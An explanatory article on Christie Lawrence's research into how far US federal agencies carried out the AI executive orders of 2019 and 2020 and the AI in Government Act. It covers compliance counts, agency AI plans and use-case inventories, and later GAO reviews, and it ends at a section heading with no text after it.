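# Christie Lawrence on implementing America's national AI strategy

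## Who is Christie Lawrence, and what was the strategy she examined?

Christie Lawrence is a lawyer and policy researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and the US government. She did her best-known work in the autumn of 2022, while a law student at Stanford, with Isaac Cui, also a law student, and Daniel E. Ho, a Stanford professor of law, political science and computer science. They listed the instructions that two presidential orders and one act of Congress on AI gave to federal bodies, and looked for public evidence that anyone had followed them. They could confirm that the government had carried out only about a quarter of the instructions.

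Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published the count on December 20, 2022, in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a version by Lawrence, Cui and Ho revised for an academic conference, followed in August 2023.

### From policy to law

Lawrence earned her bachelor's degree in public policy at Duke University. According to *Christie Lawrence*, a 2021 profile by the technology think tank ITIF, she then worked as a management consultant, and also worked at the State Department and at the Cyber Project of Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security. She next became a director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president. There she worked on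 technical standards, intellectual property and international cooperation on AI.

This work led her to law school. In *AI in Government and Governing AI* (2024), an episode of the Stanford Legal podcast, she recalled policy questions on which "I had to defer to the lawyers". Such questions include how the United States could share data with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to prevent pandemics using AI, when each country has its own data rules, and whether the law can treat a machine as an inventor. She enrolled in a joint program in law at Stanford and public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School, and was in the law class of 2024. During her studies, she interned with the federal prosecutors of the Southern District of New York, in units that handle cybercrime and civil rights, according to Stanford RegLab's *Christie Lawrence*.

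Ho founded RegLab, the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, at Stanford around 2019 to bring lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists into government agencies as partners. The Department of Labor decides claims from federal workers injured on the job, and the lab built a tool to help its claims examiners find the relevant evidence in long medical files. Lawrence worked on the advice that went with the tool. Past decisions, the easiest data to train such a tool on, contain errors, and in benefits systems like this one the best predictor of an outcome can be which examiner got the file. The lab therefore had senior examiners decide a set of old claims again, correct the mistakes and mark the evidence that mattered, so that the tool could be trained on the corrected set.

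Lawrence gave this as an example of a wider problem. She said on the podcast that, by some estimates, there are more than a hundred principles for good AI (it should be fair, accurate, explainable and so on), but they offer little help to an official who wants to follow them. Her later writing on AI regulation and on how agencies buy AI is similarly practical.

### Working with allies

Before she studied domestic AI policy, Lawrence wrote mostly about how the United States might work with other governments. In 2020 she and Sean Cordey published *The Case for Increased Transatlantic Cooperation on AI* through the Belfer Center, after reviewing more than 260 documents. They argued for closer cooperation between the United States and the European Union for three reasons: joint research would bring benefits in fields such as health, together they could counterbalance China and Russia, and, because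 they share basic values, they would do better to write AI norms jointly than to let their rules diverge.

The paper has 16 general recommendations, including regular official talks, joint research funding and early consultation on regulation, and nine more for health care, environmental science and defense. Lawrence and Cordey acknowledged obstacles, including European reluctance to treat China as an adversary and growing American isolationism. They also found that only 2 percent of the AI-related projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's main research program at the time, had American partners. They cited the American AI Initiative of February 2019 as a sign that the Trump administration had made AI a priority. Two years later, Lawrence would check the execution of three documents, including the order that launched that initiative.

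Her second project in this line was a blueprint for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended in its final report, in March 2021, that the United States and its allies set up such an institute, and Lawrence had worked on the original recommendation. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, published by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues in May 2022, laid out how it would work. The institute would have a site at an American university and run its own laboratory for basic research, applied research and the study of AI governance. It would also host visiting researchers, workshops and conferences. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic science, would anchor it at the start, and the member governments would fund it and govern it jointly.

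The case for it is partly that countries could pool the data, computing power and scarce specialists that AI research needs, and so attempt work that none could afford alone. Joint projects also tend to stall over data sharing, intellectual property and research security. Members would agree on default terms for these in a founding agreement, so that each new project wouldn't have to negotiate them. As evidence that collaboration helps, Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of publications from 2010 to 2019, in which papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited. This correlation may simply reflect strong researchers attracting more foreign partners. Zhang and colleagues had less evidence to guide their choice of institutional model, and they acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence about which kinds of research center succeed.

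One difficulty they described was that dozens of US agencies conduct federal research, whereas countries such as South Korea, Canada and Germany give one agency the main responsibility. The commission had found that allies were often unsure whom in Washington to approach about AI. Similar uncertainty, about what each agency must do and for whom, recurs throughout the study of domestic policy that Lawrence began that autumn.

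### What counts as the strategy

"America's AI Strategy", in the title of the 2022 report, refers to several documents rather than a single one. Lawrence and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2023 paper that these documents together gave the country strategic direction, and that they assessed three of them: the AI Leadership Order of 2019, the Trustworthy AI Order of 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They left out the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 because a federal advisory committee was already responsible for tracking it, and an October 2022 law on AI training for procurement staff because it was too new to judge. The researchers chose the three "pillars" themselves, but the choice is defensible, since the officials and legislators behind each text had presented it as central to American policy.

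All three have the force of law, but they are not the same kind of law. A statute such as the AI in Government Act must pass both houses of Congress, and it takes effect when the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. It then stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The president's power to issue one must come from the Constitution or existing statutes, which is why such orders open by citing both.

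*Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Trump administration's AI Leadership Order, closes with two further limits. Agencies are to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", because only Congress can provide money. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a citizen cannot sue under it to make an agency comply. Pressure to comply has to come from the White House, Congress or outsiders, who can notice a failure only from what agencies publish.

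Much of the work under all three texts fell to a few central offices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, assembles the president's budget, reviews major regulations before agencies issue them, and writes memoranda instructing agencies on how to carry out laws and presidential orders. A president's order on AI often reaches an agency's staff as an OMB memorandum, so a delay at OMB holds up everyone waiting for its instructions. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) administers the rules of the civil service. It defines the categories of federal jobs, called occupational series, and their qualifications and hiring procedures. Without a category for AI specialists, an agency finds it much harder to recruit them or even count the ones it has. The General Services Administration, which also has duties under the Act, buys goods and technology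 for the rest of the government and manages its buildings.

### The AI Leadership Order

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on February 11, 2019, launching the American AI Initiative. The order addressed the country's position in AI across industry, universities and government. It gave agencies six objectives: to invest in research, open federal data and computing power to researchers, lower barriers to the use of AI, shape technical standards, train workers, and protect American technology from rivals. The Select Committee on AI, a group of senior officials within the National Science and Technology Council, was to coordinate the effort. Its co-chairs would also decide which agencies counted as "implementing agencies", the group to which many of the duties applied.

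Some of those duties had deadlines. OMB had 90 days to ask the public which federal data and models would help AI research, and 120 days to update its guidance on how agencies catalog their data and source code. The Select Committee had 180 days to advise the president on cloud computing for federally funded research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, also had 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on AI standards. Other duties were so loosely worded that it is hard to say what would count as a breach. Agencies that fund research had to "consider" AI a priority, budget an "appropriate" amount for it, and "explore opportunities" for collaboration with outsiders.

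The order's most important provision for regulation had two steps. First, OMB had 180 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI in the private sector, with attention both to innovation and to civil liberties and privacy. Then each implementing agency with regulatory powers had another 180 days to review those powers and send OMB an Agency AI Plan for acting consistently with the memorandum. The order required agencies only to submit these plans to OMB. OMB's memorandum, issued on November 17, 2020, also required agencies to post them publicly. It included a template for agencies to list their legal authority over AI, the AI-related information they collected from the firms they regulated, and any rules they were considering.

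The drafters were less careful about what the order covered. They defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by examples such as prototypes and data sets. The definition is circular and would not have helped an official decide whether a piece of statistical software was AI.

### The Trustworthy AI Order

The second order, Executive Order 13960, covered the government's own use of AI. Trump signed it on December 3, 2020, and it appeared five days later in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). Its premise was that agencies could serve people better with AI, and that the public would accept this only if it trusted the systems. The order set nine principles for any AI an agency designs, buys or uses. The AI should be lawful; performance-driven; accurate, reliable and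 effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable.

Lawrence would later call principles of this sort hard to act on, but the order did attach some specific requirements to them. OMB had to publish a roadmap of the policy guidance it planned to write or revise. Every year, each agency had to list its uses of AI in an AI use case inventory, share the inventory with other agencies and then make it public. If a use conflicted with the principles, the agency had to plan how to fix it. OPM had to list the government's rotational programs, which lend staff from one office to another, and report on how they could bring in more people who understood AI.

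The inventory requirement covered far more of the government than the Agency AI Plans did. It applied to agencies in general, except the military, the intelligence community and independent regulatory agencies. Trump signed the order a month after losing the election and left office seven weeks later, so nearly all of the work fell to the next administration.

### The AI in Government Act

The same is true of the third pillar, the AI in Government Act, which became law later that December as a small part of an enormous spending law, Public Law 116-260. Its sponsors wanted federal use of AI to be "effective, ethical and accountable", so the act gave the central offices specific jobs, most with deadlines between spring 2021 and summer 2022.

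OMB was to issue a memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI, guard against discriminatory results, and remove obstacles to innovation. Agencies would then post their own plans for following it. OPM was to send Congress a plan for an AI occupational series, create the series, and estimate how many AI workers each agency would need. The General Services Administration was to set up a center of excellence to help other agencies adopt AI.

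The Act and the Trustworthy AI Order overlap substantially, since both relied on OMB for guidance on the government's own AI and on OPM for people who could handle it. Congress later linked the two in the defense authorization law for 2023, which it passed in the month the 2022 report came out. The law made the AI use case inventory a statutory duty and, in a section that CustomsMobile reproduces among its notes to the US Code, required OMB's director to consider the order's principles when writing the Act's guidance. Before that law, a president could have ended the inventories by revoking the order, but ending them now would take an act of Congress.

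## How much of the strategy had been carried out by late 2022?

Lawrence, Cui and Ho could confirm that federal bodies had carried out 12 (27 percent) of the 45 instructions they tracked in the two orders and the Act. Agencies had clearly failed to carry out another seven. For the remaining 26, they found no conclusive public evidence either way, so how bad the record looks depends mostly on what one assumes about them.

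### How the count worked

The researchers searched the three texts for every instruction to a federal body, such as "shall budget", "shall consider", "shall review" or "shall publish". They listed and assessed each one separately as a "line-level requirement". They excluded one unfulfilled instruction in the Trustworthy AI Order because its deadline had not passed. That left 23 requirements in the AI Leadership Order, 16 in the Trustworthy AI Order and six in the AI in Government Act.

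They then sorted the requirements by type. A time-boxed requirement has a deadline, such as the 180 days OMB had to issue its memorandum on regulating AI. An open-ended requirement calls for a definite action but has no deadline. An ongoing requirement has neither a deadline nor a concrete product, like the instruction that research agencies treat AI as a priority in their yearly budgets. The type largely determines how easily an outsider can check compliance. It is easy to check whether a report due in 90 days exists, but even an agency official might struggle to prove that the agency had "considered" something.

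Between late October and mid-November 2022, the team searched for public documents and announcements about each requirement, then marked the requirement as implemented, not implemented or unknown. They relied on public material because the three laws required public reporting. This is a fair test of a duty to publish, since a document that nobody can find does not inform the public. It is a weaker test of internal duties, such as taking part in interagency committees, which an agency could perform without leaving a public record.

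Lawrence and colleagues resolved ambiguities in the agencies' favor, assuming that officials were at least making a good-faith effort. For example, they accepted an annual supplement to the president's budget, some progress reports and an online dashboard on AI research as meeting the duty to make AI a budget priority. Part of a 2021 action plan on federal data could arguably pass for the roadmap that OMB owed under the Trustworthy AI Order, but the plan mentioned no guidance documents, so the researchers marked the roadmap as not implemented.

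The study also gave full credit for late work. The Select Committee on AI delivered its report on cloud computing about 16 months after the deadline, and OMB was about as late with its memorandum on regulating AI. OMB was about two months late in asking the public how to improve access to federal data. The study assessed whether agencies had met each requirement by November 2022, and a late report can still be useful. But many requirements were met late, so the share met on time would be lower than 27 percent.

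### The results

The tracker in the appendix to the 2022 report lists every requirement and its verdict. The last column below gives the range of possible scores for each law, from counting every unknown as a failure to counting every unknown as done.

| | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Possible share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 39–96% |
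| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 13–88% |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 17–33% |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 | 27–84% |

The range for the two executive orders is too wide to tell whether agencies mostly obeyed or mostly ignored them. The result for the Act is clearer, because four of its six requirements were not carried out and only one is unknown.

If the requirements with unknown status are left out instead, agencies had completed 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent. That rate is representative only if the unknown requirements resemble the others, which is doubtful because requirements with a date and a definite product were the easiest to assess.

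At least one of the unknowns was probably a failure. The researchers could not tell whether OPM had made its required inventory of rotational programs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that OPM said it had created the inventory after a request for data in June 2023. One example cannot show how the other 25 would have turned out, but it suggests that the 84 percent at the top of the range is too high.

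The published figures also contain some errors. The text of the 2023 paper gives "11 of 45 requirements, or roughly 27 percent", but 11 of 45 is 24 percent, and adding the 26 unknown and seven unimplemented requirements to 11 makes 44. The appendix gives 12, which fits both the percentage and the total. The paper's summary table also appears to have the "Implemented" and "Not Implemented" headings swapped. As printed, it lists 67 percent of the AI in Government Act's requirements as implemented, while the text beside it says that nobody had met any of the Act's four deadlines.

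The researchers' headline claim is that they could verify "fewer than 40 percent" of the requirements as implemented. This is accurate but imprecise, because a reader could easily take it to mean just under 40 percent. The only result near that level is the 39 percent for the AI Leadership Order alone.

A more basic objection is that every requirement counts equally, although considering AI in a budget takes far less work than creating a new federal occupation. Lawrence and colleagues accepted this criticism and published the full tracker so that readers could judge individual items. They replied that the government had not done the important things either, such as issuing guidance on buying and using AI, creating a job category for AI specialists and estimating how many it needed. Counting requirements equally also gives the most weight to the AI Leadership Order, which contains half of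 them and accounts for nine of the 12 that were implemented. If each of the three laws counted equally, the share implemented would fall from 27 to 23 percent.

### The four missed deadlines

The AI in Government Act had the highest rate of clear failure, although it was the only one of the three texts that Congress had passed. Its one confirmed success was the AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration. The government had missed all four of its deadlines:

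- By May 2021, OPM was to send Congress a plan for an AI occupational series.
- By October 2021, OMB was to issue its memorandum on buying and using AI.
- By April 2022, agencies were to post plans for following that memorandum.
- By July 2022, OPM was to create the series and estimate each agency's need for AI workers.

Delays at two offices, OMB and OPM, account for all four of these failures, because agencies could not plan to follow a memorandum that did not exist.

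GAO reached a similar conclusion in December 2023, after reviewing the central offices and 23 large civilian agencies and interviewing officials. It confirmed that the Center of Excellence existed and that the Commerce Department had written its plan for AI standards. It also found that OMB still had not issued the guidance and that OPM had neither created nor updated a job series. Of the 23 agencies, 10 had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

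OMB issued its memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024, almost two and a half years late. Government Executive (2024) reported that it required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had also instructed OMB to write such guidance, so the Act may not have contributed much to the memorandum. GAO judged in May 2024 that OMB had done most of what the Act required but had not given agencies the template for their plans.

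The agencies' plans had to wait for the memorandum. From 2024, OMB required agencies to publish Compliance Plans explaining how they would follow its rules, so the plans due in April 2022 began to appear at least two years late. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with another memorandum, M-25-21, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

OPM's work on the job category has taken even longer. In July 2023, OPM first published a list of the skills AI workers need, just over a year late according to MeriTalk. At a House hearing about three years after the Act passed, Representative Nancy Mace complained that OPM still had not identified gaps in AI talent or created the job category.

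OPM had a substantive reason for resisting a single series. Government Executive (2024) reported that OPM's research had found federal employees doing AI work in many occupations. OPM also surveyed the government's civil engineers as part of a study of how AI affects their work and what AI skills they need. Moving civil engineers who use AI into a separate AI category could make little sense, because they are still civil engineers. OPM therefore planned guidance covering several kinds of job, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024).

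OPM acknowledged in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* that the Act allowed it to either create an occupational series or "update and improve" an existing one. GAO found that OPM had done neither by May 2024, though it had estimated the number of federal AI jobs and forecast how many people would hold them.

GAO's recommendation on the series was still open in July 2025. By then, agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations. Two concerned OPM's rotational programs, one a Department of Transportation plan, and one OMB's missing roadmap. OMB had argued that Biden's AI order, which listed its tasks and deadlines, made a separate roadmap unnecessary. GAO agreed in July 2024 that the order satisfied the requirement, but President Trump revoked the order six months later.

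OPM has since dealt with AI jobs through an existing series. *Job Titling Guidance in Alignment with Executive Order 14170* allows agencies to advertise for an "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Engineer", but the person hired is officially an IT specialist in series 2210. OPM then issued a new standard for that series in April 2026 (*Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*, 2026), which it presented as part of a broader reform of federal hiring. The new standard could satisfy the Act's option of improving an existing series if it properly covers AI work.

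More revisions may follow. On November 30, 2026, Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported that OPM had begun a review that will eventually cover more than 600 job series. The review began more than four years after the Act's deadline for the AI series. The plan that OPM owed Congress in May 2021 has received less attention. In 2023 GAO asked OPM for the series, the estimates and the forecasts, but made no recommendation about the plan.

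In its September 2025 review, GAO still listed the AI in Government Act among the laws that placed current duties on agencies, and the Center of Excellence among those duties. It also listed both Trump orders. Across these and other laws, orders and memoranda, GAO counted 94 AI requirements that applied to the whole government or affected it broadly. Officials from OMB and the White House science office declined to meet with the auditors, though the science office sent written comments. The figure of 94 does not update the Stanford count, because GAO set out to describe the requirements, not to test compliance with them.

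### Tracking Biden's order

Researchers at Stanford's HAI, RegLab and Center for Research on Foundation Models applied a similar method to Executive Order 14110, the order on AI that Biden signed on October 30, 2023. They divided it into 150 requirements, more than three times as many as in the three earlier texts combined. Stanford HAI refers users of the resulting tracker to the 2023 paper by Lawrence, Cui and Ho for definitions of the requirement types.

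The new tracker separated claims from evidence more clearly than the old one. For each requirement, it recorded the status according to the White House, according to the responsible agency, and as far as an outsider could verify. The researchers marked a requirement as implemented only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet. Otherwise they marked it "in progress" or "not verifiably implemented".

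The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful AI models, including the results of safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had done so, and the secretary of commerce described the effort in public. But the department did not reveal which companies had to report, and the order required it to keep collecting information, so the Stanford team marked the requirement as in progress.

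At 90 days, the team could confirm 11 of the 21 requirements that were due and that the White House said were complete, or 52 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. At 180 days, it could confirm 49 of 69, or 71 percent. These percentages are not comparable with the 27 percent from 2022, because the earlier study counted nearly every requirement in three laws, including vague ones with no deadline, while the later checks covered only dated tasks that the White House said it had finished. Even so, the Stanford researchers saw improvement in both the pace of the work and the White House's willingness to report on it through fact sheets, which listed claims that outsiders could check.

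An unconfirmed claim could still be true. In September 2024 GAO published its own review of 13 of the order's requirements, which covered managing AI policy and hiring AI specialists. Government Executive reported that GAO's auditors, using evidence supplied by the agencies, found that the six responsible bodies had fully implemented all 13. GAO had selected the 13, and many were organizational tasks such as setting up a task force or reviewing hiring rules, so the finding can't be generalized to the rest of the order.

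The Stanford team last updated the tracker's verdicts in June 2024. It stopped work on the tracker after Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

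## Did agencies publish their AI plans and lists of AI uses?

Two of the 45 instructions applied to many agencies. One required them to publish an Agency AI Plan, and the other an AI use case inventory. The tracker records each instruction as a single failure, no matter how many agencies missed it, so Lawrence, Cui and Ho also searched for the documents agency by agency. By November 2022 they had found plans from five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish one, and inventories from only about half of the agencies known to use AI. Large agencies have since become much better at publishing such documents, but the inventories still have gaps.

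### Agency AI Plans

OMB's memorandum M-21-06 asked each agency for a plan by May 17, 2021. The plan had to describe the agency's legal powers over AI, the rules it was considering, any laws that limited how it could collect or share information about AI, the regulatory barriers that companies and others had complained of, and the most important uses of AI in the industries it oversaw.

The memorandum did not name the agencies that had to produce a plan, and the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI, who were supposed to choose them, did not publish a list. Lawrence and colleagues asked a committee member and got no answer, so they made their own list. It combined the cabinet-level departments and agencies, the 19 independent regulatory agencies named in federal law (such as the Securities and Exchange Commission), and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

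This produced a list of 41 agencies, including unlikely ones such as OMB, which was supposed to receive the plans. The researchers acknowledged that the list might be too long or too short. But even if only half of the 41 owed a plan, about three-quarters of those would have failed to publish one.

The team searched for the plans as a member of the public might, checking the web address OMB had specified, Google, each agency's own search engine, and the government's AI website. Eighteen months after the deadline, they found plans from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and USAID.

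The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, 32 active collections of AI-related information, ten regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. It had already written an AI strategy, and one of its agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, had a plan for regulating medical devices that use AI. Lawrence and colleagues thought this earlier work explained the quality of its answers.

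Only one of the five published plans identified any legal power over AI. Veterans Affairs, EPA and USAID all reported that no statute gave them authority to regulate it. This is unsurprising for USAID, which distributed foreign aid, but the researchers doubted that all the agencies had made a serious effort to find such authority.

The Department of Transportation had not published a plan, which was notable because it regulates both aviation and vehicle safety. The Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development, the Federal Trade Commission, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau hadn't published plans either. A few agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had published general AI strategies, but these contained too little about regulation to count as plans.

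### AI use case inventories

Many more agencies were subject to the inventory requirement. The researchers identified 220, starting with 278 bodies in a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. They then removed the bodies that the Trustworthy AI Order exempted and adjusted for others that had closed or changed names.

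The Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior federal technology officials, told agencies to complete their lists by March 22, 2022. The 2023 paper treats this as the deadline for publication, but the guidance quoted in its appendix is about uploading the lists to an internal government site. Under the order, agencies had up to 120 days after completing a list to publish it. Even so, the lists should have been public by late July, about three months before the search began.

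The table gives the number of agencies without an inventory. The middle column counts each sub-agency separately, and treats it as having an inventory if its parent's list included any of the sub-agency's uses. The last column counts a department and all its sub-agencies as one.

| Agencies | Missing, sub-agencies counted separately | Missing, parent agencies only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
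| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known AI uses | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The 76 percent figure is weak evidence that agencies disobeyed the order, because many small agencies may have had no AI to list. Agencies with more than 400 employees are a better test because they are more likely to use AI, but some of them may also have had nothing to report.

The researchers therefore looked separately at agencies with independent evidence of AI use from *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues for the Administrative Conference. That team had searched for AI at 142 large federal bodies in 2019. Of the agencies where they found it, 49 were subject to the inventory requirement, and 23 of those had not published an inventory three years later. A lack of AI is not a plausible explanation for most of these missing inventories.

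This test may miss some agencies that used AI and include others that did not. The earlier report covered only machine learning, while the order defined AI more broadly, and agencies had probably adopted more AI since 2019. But the report also included planned uses, and agencies may have abandoned some tools. When Lawrence and colleagues rechecked the 23 parent agencies, they were unsure about two, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the US International Trade Commission, neither of which had an inventory. Excluding those two, nine of the remaining 21 agencies still lacked one.

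The text of the 2023 paper mistakenly says that "only 11" of the 23 parent agencies had published an inventory. The paper's list of the agencies shows 12 with an inventory and 11 without. One of the 11 without is Housing and Urban Development, which had announced that it had no relevant uses of AI, although the 2020 report had found some.

Compliance was better among the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers (CFO) Act of 1990. OMB has more authority over how these agencies are managed. The inventory requirement applied to 22 of them, and 17 had published either an inventory or a statement that they had nothing to list.

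### Gaps in the published lists

Customs and Border Protection uses a facial recognition system, the Traveler Verification Service, to match images of people entering and leaving the country. The agency had been open about the system, publishing six privacy impact assessments and a website about its use of biometrics. The system was also one of the most sensitive uses of AI at the agency's parent, the Department of Homeland Security. But the department's inventory didn't include it, though it listed other AI at the border agency.

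The Department of Energy's list had 45 entries: 34 from Idaho National Laboratory, ten from the Office of Electricity and one from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Yet the department's fossil energy office had advertised "over 60 AI-enabled projects" in 2020. Some of those may have been research projects, which the order exempted, but Lawrence and colleagues still considered 45 implausibly low for the whole department. Each of the three offices gave a single person as the contact for all its entries. The researchers suspected that only these offices had put someone in charge of the inventory.

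The entries also varied in detail. US Citizenship and Immigration Services wrote that a fingerprint model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions and might have avoided 42,763 extra appointments in 2020. It also wrote that staff would have to retake prints in 11 percent of encounters. These figures help readers judge whether the tool is worthwhile. The FBI's entry for software that prioritizes incoming tips had no performance figures, though the order let agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement information.

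### What agencies had to guess

Some of the inconsistency came from unclear instructions. The order did not specify whether an agency with no AI had to publish an empty list, so a missing list could mean either that the agency had nothing to report or that it had not prepared one. Housing and Urban Development, the National Science Foundation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology publicly stated that they had no uses to report.

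It was also unclear who should report for sub-agencies. The Department of Transportation, for example, could have included the Federal Aviation Administration's AI in its own inventory or left that agency to publish one. In practice, almost all inventories came from parent agencies. If a department's list had no entries for a sub-agency, readers could not tell whether it had no AI or had failed to respond to the department. The US Geological Survey accounted for 55 of the 65 uses in the Department of the Interior's inventory. Some of these seemed to be joint projects with the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which had reported no uses themselves.

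The order's definition of AI also caused problems. It came from the 2019 defense authorization law and included techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could cover a lot of ordinary software. The order exempted research and development, as well as AI "embedded within common commercial products", such as word processors. Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT might count as a common commercial product even when an agency relies on it for important work.

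Agencies interpreted these rules very differently. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 entries, many of them for scientific research, but the border agency's facial recognition system was not listed.

### Publication after the 2022 report

The 2023 paper lists eight agencies as having published an inventory or an explanation since the 2022 report came out. By its own account, only five were new: the Departments of Education and the Treasury, the General Services Administration, the Small Business Administration and OPM. Interior and Transportation already had inventories in 2022, and Housing and Urban Development had already posted its statement.

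The report's publicity may have prompted some agencies to publish their inventories, but agencies also had a new statutory duty to do so. Many inventories still had problems in December 2023, when GAO recommended that 15 agencies add required information and make sure their data followed the guidance.

Agencies did much better with Compliance Plans. By late September 2024, each agency had to publish either a plan or a written determination that it did not use the kinds of AI covered by OMB's 2024 memorandum. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), including Ho, checked 266 agencies that October for *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They contrasted the 12 percent of agencies that had published Agency AI Plans with the 86 percent that had published Compliance Plans or written determinations.

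The 86 percent refers to 30 of 35 large agencies, made up of all 24 CFO Act agencies and six of the 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Of all 266 agencies, only 55, or 21 percent, had published anything, and 13 of those documents were determinations that the agency did not use AI. But 21 percent understates compliance, because many sub-agencies relied on their department's plan. When Wang and colleagues counted sub-agencies with their parent departments, the share rose to 55 of 86, or 64 percent.

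A fairer comparison uses the same agencies for both requirements. Nineteen of the CFO Act agencies were also among the 41 in the 2022 search. Five of these 19, or 26 percent, had published an Agency AI Plan 18 months after the deadline, while all 19 published a Compliance Plan within several weeks of the deadline for that plan. The improvement among large agencies was therefore about as big as in the headline figures. The Compliance Plans may also have been easier to write, since an agency had to describe its own operations rather than its legal powers over an industry.

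Wang and colleagues also scored the 42 actual plans on 18 criteria. They based the criteria on OMB's template, which they reconstructed from wording that recurred across the plans. Thirty-seven agencies mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 31 described how they would collect AI uses from their sub-agencies. Only 23 explained how they would make their inventories comprehensive. The Treasury Department complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing, so the ambiguity Lawrence and colleagues found in 2022 remained.

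The plans were less detailed on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Twenty-five agencies had internal guidance on it, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked. The State Department required a person to review all output from generative AI tools, while the Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside tools. These scores measure only what agencies wrote, and an agency with a good plan may not follow it.

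OMB's 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, kept the requirement and gave agencies 180 days to publish new Compliance Plans.

### The 2025 inventories

The latest governmentwide inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The article reports a 105 percent increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70 percent. The percentages differ because Government Executive used a 2024 total of 1,757. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which matches FedScoop's percentage. The lower total is probably an earlier, incomplete count.

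The number of agencies reporting AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The number of large agencies stayed at 13, so all the growth came from midsize and small ones. Government Executive's count of 56 agencies may include some that filed a return but had no uses to list.

Some of the increase reflects changes in reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA had started including research and development projects that it previously left out. The Department of Energy's list grew in 2023, which the department attributed to clearer rules on research, then shrank in 2024 and more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025. Even without NASA, the government added about 1,000 uses.

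Several agencies published late. The administration had moved the deadline from December 2, 2025, to January 28, 2026, because of a 43-day government shutdown. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* first appeared on February 10. The Small Business Administration did not publish its list until March, and GAO found that this was the agency's first public list of its AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. So whatever the agency had posted by 2023 was probably a statement that it had no AI uses to list. Lawrence and colleagues did not count it as compliance, because they had strong evidence that the agency used AI.

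The inventories now also identify "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum standards for managing risk. These made up 12 percent of the 2025 total, compared with roughly 16 percent in the riskier categories the Biden administration used. A use counts as high-impact only if AI is a "principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. Agencies decided that 110 uses normally presumed high-impact did not qualify. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI was simply part of the decision-making process.

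Some information has become harder to find. Not every agency maintains the identification numbers that let readers follow an AI use from year to year. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has most of the high-impact uses, described in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI, but its 2025 inventory is less detailed. Friedler said the department may still be taking the same care, but the lack of detail made her less confident of it.

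## Why did agencies fall short, and what did Lawrence propose?

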